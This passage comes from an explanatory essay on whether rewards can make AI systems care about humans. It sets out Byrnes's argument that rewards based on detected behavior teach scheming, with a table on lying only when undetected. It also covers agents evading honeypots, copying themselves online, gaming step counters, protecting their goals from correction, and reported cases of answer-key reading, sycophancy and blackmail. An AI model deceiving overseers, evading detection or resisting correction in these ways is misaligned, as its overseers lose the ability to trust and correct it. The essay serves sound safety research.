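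Jhaveri and colleagues found a related effect without steering. When they repeatedly rejected answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B, the model expressed more frustration and broke more rules. For example, it became 38 percentage points more likely to read an answer key. Training the model on its own accounts of solving problems reduced its frustration and rule-breaking, even after the same history of rejection. The researchers call the results preliminary, and the rejection was part of the conversation, not a training reward.

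The closest evidence on rewarding approval concerns warmth. Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotion vectors also influence sycophancy, and that steering against the positive ones made the model less sycophantic but harsher. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic*, trained five models to respond more warmly. The models then made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when the users said they were sad. A reward for pleasing people might similarly select an eager-to-please character that also flatters people in situations outside its training. This is an extrapolation, because the researchers trained the models on examples of warm replies rather than with a reward. The theory behind it is also unsettled. *The persona selection model* leaves open how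 much of an assistant's behavior the account explains, and *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that it is already incomplete for today's models.

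## Would a reward copied from humans produce care for humans?

A machine can behave kindly because kindness earns it high ratings. Developers also want to know whether it would stay kind if kindness no longer earned high ratings. Caring about people here means wanting them to do well for their own sake.

Byrnes thinks that care requires an unusual kind of reward that responds to what the learner is thinking, as he believes human social drives do. Beren Millidge, who co-wrote the proposal to keep separate values for food and water, thinks that empathy tends to arise without any special reward, because a learner applies what it has learned about its own welfare to others. He also thinks that people's values form largely through language and culture. Other researchers hold that language models get their values mainly from human writing, and that rewards then select among behaviors the models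 have already learned.

### Punishing lies and punishing detected lies

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that behaviorist rewards, which depend only on outward behavior and the state of the world, will eventually make capable machines scheme. A scheming machine, in his sense, pretends to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control or do something terrible. By this definition, a machine is scheming even if it always behaves well because it never finds such a chance.

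A developer can penalize only the lies that a person or program detects, so a penalty for lying gives the machine the same training signal as a penalty for getting caught. Suppose a machine has 100 opportunities to lie, and it earns 1 for an honest answer, 2 for an undetected lie and −10 for a detected lie.

| The machine's rule | Total if overseers would detect 90 of the lies | Total if they would detect 99 |
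|---|---|---|
| Never lie | 100 | 100 |
| Always lie | −880 | −988 |
| Lie only when nobody will notice | **110** | **101** |

Better oversight shrinks the advantage of selective lying but doesn't remove it until detection is perfect. These totals assume the machine knows which lies will go unnoticed. If it can only estimate the chance of detection, d, a lie earns 2 − 12d on average, which beats honesty only when d is below about 8 percent. A machine that understands its overseers poorly therefore does best by being honest, and lying becomes more attractive as it gets better at predicting them.

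Byrnes then argues that a machine that has learned to like undetected rule-breaking would, given the chance, put a copy of itself on the internet to gather money and power. Such a copy would help with almost any goal. It could buy computing power for a machine that wants to win video games, or hire ghostwriters for one that wants to produce a great scientific paper. Byrnes admits that this doesn't necessarily follow, because training often fails to find the strategy with the highest reward. One reason, shown by the earlier example of the bad poem, is that training mostly strengthens what a model already does often.

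Developers could try to train the desire away with honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave. Byrnes replies that a machine caught in one would learn to recognize traps better, not to dislike misbehaving. A prisoner punished for several escape attempts would still leave if a riot left the gate open. But the prisoner wanted freedom before the first punishment, so the comparison takes for granted a desire whose origin is in dispute. A machine that met convincing traps from the start might never develop that desire.

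Byrnes thinks the desire would develop from small violations that nobody catches, as flattery gradually turns into manipulation and leaving out a detail turns into covering one's tracks. He gave this part of the essay less weight after a reader criticized it.

Another objection is that a learner should settle on "follow the rules" because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Byrnes answers that game-playing programs already learn rules with exceptions, such as that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad unless the ghost is blue. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he adds that both honesty and avoiding detection require a model of what other people believe. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can carry out complex projects of many kinds.) He expects a machine to learn to avoid detection first, because people get annoyed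 as soon as they notice a lie.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has suggested using a reward function that gets smarter along with the learner. Byrnes grants that AI assistants could keep a machine from going very far wrong. But he argues that they would still miss some violations, and that they might scheme too if developers had trained them the same way.

A more promising remedy is MONA, which rewards each step according to whether an overseer approves of it, not how things eventually turn out. A machine trained this way gains little from a long secret plan. Byrnes rejects the method mainly because he thinks it would make machines much less capable, which is an objection to its usefulness rather than its safety. If developers could get enough useful work out of such machines, behaviorist rewards might be acceptable.

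### Rewards grounded in experience

The dispute became more concrete in 2025, when David Silver, who had worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and the textbook author Richard Sutton published *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect future agents to learn mainly by acting in the world instead of from human data. Rewards would come from measurements such as profit, exam results or heart rate.

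Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that selects and combines these signals to suit the user's goal, so that users can steer such an agent. If the goal were "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the combination to correct any misalignment. A little human feedback could then guide a large amount of independent learning. Silver has argued that an agent told to make paperclips would change its behavior once it detected it was causing people distress, though he says making this safe will take an enormous amount of research.

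Byrnes's reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), lists ways an agent could exploit such rewards. The agent could strap the user's step counter to a paint shaker, force the user to exercise, or bribe whoever grades the Spanish exam. If the reward included signs of happiness, the agent could make people show those signs. Byrnes argues that choosing flexibly among 100 signals doesn't help if every combination is dangerous.

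User feedback would fix some of these problems. Suppose the reward is the number of steps divided by 10,000, plus ten times the user's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1. An honest coach who gets the user to walk 8,000 steps, with a satisfaction of 0.7, earns 7.8. A coach who uses a paint shaker to register 50,000 steps earns 5 if the user finds out and satisfaction falls to 0, but 12 if the user doesn't find out and satisfaction stays at 0.7. Feedback corrects only what the user can see, and punishing lies has the same limit.

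A defender might answer that a young agent is too weak to coerce anyone, so it would be punished for trying and could come to dislike coercion. Byrnes agrees that developers will fix the failures they notice. He expects these fixes to improve demonstrations until an agent plans well enough to hide its intentions. If he is right, early successes can't show whether the reward produces care for humans.

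Grounded rewards have another problem that doesn't depend on deception. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. For example, walking is a means to fitness, but an agent that treated steps as the goal would keep urging a user with a broken ankle to walk.

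Silver is now trying to build a learner of this general kind. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin announce an investment in his new company, which plans a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience, with no pre-training. Such a machine would have no human text to absorb values from.

### Values from text

Byrnes is more trusting of language models, and accepts a chatbot's kindness as some evidence that the chatbot isn't pretending, with caveats about unusual situations and further training. During the first stage of training, a model that sees the letter "a" come next becomes more likely to write "a" itself. This turns observation directly into behavior, so the model copies human kindness without needing a motive. A person who sees a stranger line up for ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but still needs a reason to join the line. People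 also choose whom to copy, and are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it than if someone they despise does.

Reward then changes how often the model does what it has learned. When developers penalize a model for drifting from its earlier behavior, the ideal result of training is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a helpful reply starts with a probability of 0.5 and an elaborate deception with a probability of one in a million. The deception becomes as likely as the helpful reply only if its reward is higher by β × ln(500,000), or about 13.1β. With β at 1, it needs an extra reward of 13.1, but with β at 0.1 it needs only 1.3. Human text can therefore protect a model from a flawed reward, but the protection weakens as developers let the reward change the model more.

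Byrnes expects this to happen. In mid-2025 he thought that language models got most of their abilities from text, and that training on human ratings was too weak to produce dangerous planning. He was less confident about training on tasks with checkable answers, since models trained that way had often lied and cheated. As reinforcement learning supplies more of a model's abilities, his reason for trusting language models weakens.

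Some later work suggests the same. *Physics of RL* (2026) presents a simplified mathematical model in which training on more varied tasks can make reward-seeking dominate, even if it is very rare at first. A plausible reason is that thinking about how to get reward helps with every task, while most habits help with only a few. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports that signs of motivations like reward-seeking are starting to appear in real models. The chatbots that manipulated only the vulnerable 2 percent of simulated users come closest to the selective misbehavior Byrnes predicts, although their behavior depended on which users would approve, not on whether anyone was watching.

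The experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues fit the text view better. Cheating led to wider misbehavior only when the researchers had not permitted it. Cheating earned reward either way, so its wider effects depended on what the models already understood about cheating. Byrnes could reply that permitted cheating gives a model no practice at secretly breaking rules.

Good behavior is harder to interpret because a skilled schemer would pass most tests, as would a model that cared about people. Anthropic says that the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmails anyone, but either kind of model could behave this way. Byrnes makes a similar point about OpenAI's o3 model. He expected developers to train away its lies because they were obvious, but that would reveal nothing about lies that people fail to notice. Good behavior under observation also gives his own theory little support,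 since rival theories predict it too.

A reader's comment on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that culture shaped much of human morality too. For most of history, people lived alongside slaves and saw nothing wrong with it, despite their innate compassion. Ideas such as utilitarianism, which gives everyone's welfare equal weight, came from reasoning and spread through language, and some people eventually felt them deeply. The commenter would rather see the world ruled by a being with the morals of Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, than by a randomly chosen human.

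Byrnes replies that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, especially from those they admire. He adds that every moral movement appeals to some innate feeling, and that a cause without such appeal, such as giving trees an even number of leaves, attracts no campaigners. The two positions are compatible for people, because compassion can be the motive while culture determines who receives it. They differ about machines, since Byrnes doubts that imitating text will keep providing that motive as the use of reinforcement learning grows and competition favors more determined, rule-bending systems.

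### Does empathy arise by default?

Millidge (2023) argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that basic empathy can arise from the way brains learn to predict reward, without having to evolve separately. A brain can't experience the reward of every possible situation, so it learns to predict reward from its internal representation of events. If it represents "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" similarly, it will predict low reward for her pain too. Evolution could then adjust this response, often by reducing it toward rivals and outsiders.

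Byrnes's *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) argues that empathy does not arise by default. A child who loves tofu may be pleased to see feta for the first time because the two look similar, but will learn the difference at the first bite. In the same way, a brain that can tell its own meals from a friend's will soon learn that only its own meals taste good and relieve hunger.

A small example shows how both could happen. Suppose a predictor adds two weights, one for "someone is getting a hug" and one for "it's me". A child's own hugs give a reward of 1, so if both weights start at 0 and change at the same rate, each reaches 0.5. When the child first sees someone else get a hug, the predictor predicts a reward of 0.5, which is the spillover Millidge describes. But watching the hug brings no reward, so with a learning rate of 0.5, the weight for "someone is getting a hug" falls to 0.25. After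 many hugs of both kinds, that weight approaches 0 and the weight for "it's me" approaches 1.

Byrnes concedes that the two situations will always activate some of the same neurons, because both involve the idea of a hug. He thinks evolved circuits may use this overlap to produce sympathy, but he objects that overlap doesn't create a lasting motive. *Social drives 1* argues that a desire persists only if it matches a real pattern in the reward.

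Other people's happiness might be part of such a pattern. One commenter suggests that young social animals depend so heavily on others that others' welfare predicts their own. Byrnes doubts that this lesson would last. He wasn't allowed to drive as a child, but he started without a second thought once he was old enough. Teenagers often care little about their parents' happiness even while they still depend on them.

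Another defense is that people predict what others feel by simulating it with their own emotional systems, so imagining someone's pain is itself unpleasant. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* proposes that the brain records other people's emotions in the same place as its own, which would make people empathize by default with anyone who seems similar to them. But a person can simulate a feeling and react with the opposite one. For example, a player who makes a comeback may vividly imagine an opponent's dismay and enjoy it.

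Byrnes's argument is more convincing for a learner that keeps learning from its own selfish rewards. Millidge's mechanism could still matter if something stops this learning from correcting the spillover. Byrnes accepts that an evolved mechanism could do this, and thinks Millidge's reply to him may have relied on one. If developers stopped training a machine early, it might also keep its spillover, but it would keep its other mistakes too.

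### Fitting the reward too closely or too loosely

Byrnes calls the process by which rewards shape a learner's desires "sculpting". Someone who tries a new activity and loves it gains a new desire, whereas someone who finds out that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains only a new belief. The more a learner updates its desires, the more closely they match its reward function, including the function's flaws. In what Byrnes calls over-sculpting, a machine rewarded for people's positive feedback might eventually learn to threaten their families to get it.

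Halting the updates leads to under-sculpting, and his example is a person who avoids an addictive drug. The brain's reward function would assign the drug a very high reward, but the person has never taken it and expects it to ruin their life. Suppose the person values taking the drug at −5, and the reward would be +10. One dose would cause a prediction error of +15, which at a learning rate of 0.5 would raise the value to 2.5. The person never takes the drug, so the error never occurs and the value stays at −5. Some people go further and change the reward itself, as when a person addicted to opioids takes naltrexone, which blocks the opioids' effects.

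Most people would call this foresight wise, but a machine could use it to avoid experiences that would correct a bad goal, or to change its own code. Its aims would then depend on whatever it happened to want when it began protecting them, which is hard for a developer to predict. Byrnes doesn't think every machine must resist change, since people often welcome changes in their own values as they grow older.

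A developer could also choose a goal and fix it, for instance by finding the concept of human flourishing inside a machine and making it permanently desirable. This causes trouble when the world changes. A person who wonders whether a strange new technology would help people flourish can imagine it and consult their own moral feelings. A machine without those feelings has only associations, some of which may fit the new case while others don't. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes says he finds both options unacceptable. If forced to choose, he would mostly let the goal keep updating, because that is what people already do.

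He uses a thought experiment to show what might make continued learning safe. A supernatural being offers someone a button. On the first day, pressing it would save 100,000 people from HIV but put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away to ever affect us. The person presses it. The offers get worse each day, and on the tenth, pressing the button would get the person's spouse a small bubble tea but destroy a planet of happy aliens. The person refuses, even though nobody would ever know if they pressed it.

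Byrnes compares this person with an AI that nobody ever catches. The AI breaks a minor rule, gains something and receives no penalty, so it becomes more willing to break a bigger one. The person receives a penalty because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself. If the gain is worth +1 and the thought is worth −5, the person's total is −4, while the AI's is +1.

At first Byrnes attributed much of this difference to selective learning, since people don't unlearn whom to care about when others are absent. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says he overstated the connection. Pausing some updates produces phobias and caution, not kindness. Kindness comes from a reward that depends on the right thing, in this case the person's belief about whether the aliens are happy. This makes the example a stronger argument for rewards based on thoughts,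 but engineers still have the harder job of identifying the right thoughts in a machine.

### What human variation implies

Not everyone would refuse the tenth offer. One reader guessed that at least 1 to 5 percent of people would keep pressing the button, and argued that the police and dependence on others explain more good behavior than social instincts do. Byrnes largely agreed. He uses human kindness to show that such motives are possible, not that everyone has them.

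Psychopathy is hard to explain if empathy arises by default. People with psychopathic traits can be good at working out what others feel, so they seem to have the learning abilities that should produce empathy, yet they care little about those feelings. Those who think empathy arises by default can say that something suppressed it, and one commenter points to abusive childhoods. Byrnes puts more weight on innate differences. He notes that identical twins raised apart have personalities about as similar as those of identical twins raised together, although this is evidence about personality in general rather than psychopathy specifically.

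If innate settings matter that much, a roughly human design could produce a cruel machine as well as a kind one. The machine could also care about some people and not others, like the many slave owners who were loving parents. Byrnes would therefore leave out spite where possible and tune the machine's detectors to respond to all people.

Even copying only some human rewards could go wrong. Byrnes now thinks that Sympathy Reward alone would lead a very powerful machine to maximize pleasure, perhaps by strapping everyone to tables with heroin drips. He wants Approval Reward to counteract this by making the machine proud of being honest and of respecting people's wishes. But people may be honest partly because they can imagine getting caught. A machine far more powerful than anyone around it might find that idea absurd and lose its reason to be honest. He answers that people also try to live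 up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, whom they can't hope to manipulate. He concludes that a machine could stay virtuous despite a great imbalance of power, but only with the right setup.

Byrnes's preferred setup relies on how hobbies become part of a person's identity. Someone may become a proud wine expert because admired friends love wine, or because they love wine themselves and come to admire others who do. Byrnes favors the second route for machines, in which the love of the thing comes first, because a machine that mainly wanted an admired person's approval might learn to seem honest instead of being honest. He would give the machine a strong dislike of confusion and hope that this grew into pride in finding and sharing the truth. He has no detailed design and says he expects even this plan to fail, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

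### An experiment in learned care

Since 2025, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has proposed that machines should have something like maternal instincts toward people. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, asks how a machine could acquire such a disposition, and puts the machine in the role of the child rather than the mother. A "mother" network teaches a "child" network to judge harm and is then removed.

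In the simulated world, people get thirsty and ask for water, which the child must bring within two steps. The water is sometimes poisoned. The child also has its own task that earns reward. A fixed list grades the outcome for the person as 1 for relief or no harm, 0.2 for failing to bring water in time, and 0 for poisoning. The child learns to estimate how acceptable each action is, including what it will make possible later. If it estimates any actions at 0.5 or higher, it chooses the one it values most among them.

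Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the child did its own task now, it would harm nobody immediately, but it would have too little time left to replace the water and then serve it, so only replacing the water passes the test. When Balogh removed the child's ability to look ahead, the child sometimes failed to help people it could have helped.

The strict veto is important because under it no reward is large enough to make the child neglect the person. Suppose the child instead multiplied the value of each action by its acceptability. If helping is worth 3 with an acceptability of 1, and neglect has an acceptability of 0.2, the child will neglect the person once its own task is worth more than 15. Balogh also proves that a learner whose goal and information ignore what happens to others will behave identically if someone changes the labels for harm, so concern for others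 must come from outside that goal.

With protections that rejected any update that would spoil these judgments, the networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. They also completed 270 episodes of a second task, which involved speaking to people, without a harmful word. A learned limit can therefore survive further training and growing selfish rewards, at least in a tiny world. The guarantees rely on an exact description of each situation, which in the water world uses 27 fixed roles. Balogh also did not test a child more capable than its mother.

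The child's own reward also remains selfish. The child refrains from harm because the veto removes harmful options, whereas Byrnes wants a machine that would dislike them. Balogh has no general result on whether the child would keep the veto if it could remove it, and that question is the part of Hinton's proposal that bears most directly on care.

### Results that would favor each answer

The clearest test of Byrnes's answer would use learners that had never seen human text. Researchers could train one group with penalties for detected harm, and another with a reward that also responded to the learner's beliefs about others' welfare. They would then give both groups chances to benefit from harm that nobody could detect. The results would strongly support Byrnes's view if only the second group refrained, and continued to refrain through long further training. They would count against it if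 the first group also refrained despite being able to tell that nobody would find out.

Empathy by default predicts that a learner with purely selfish rewards will sometimes give up reward to help others, and will keep doing so after it has learned that their pleasure brings it no reward. Researchers could also resume ordinary reward training on the models that Carauleanu and colleagues trained to represent themselves and others similarly. If the drop in deception lasted, that would support Millidge's view. Byrnes would expect the effect to fade wherever deception earned reward.

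Developers could test how much text shapes a model's values by varying the text it is trained on and the amount of reinforcement learning that follows. Text would be the main source of those values if models trained on different moral traditions still had different values after heavy reinforcement learning with the same rewards, but not if they all converged on the values the rewards reinforced.

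All these tests require the learner to believe that nobody is watching, but capable models may recognize a test. Researchers would therefore also need to measure what happens inside the model when it considers harming someone. Byrnes's proposal would require measurements accurate enough to use as part of the reward, and they would have to stay accurate while the model learned from that reward.
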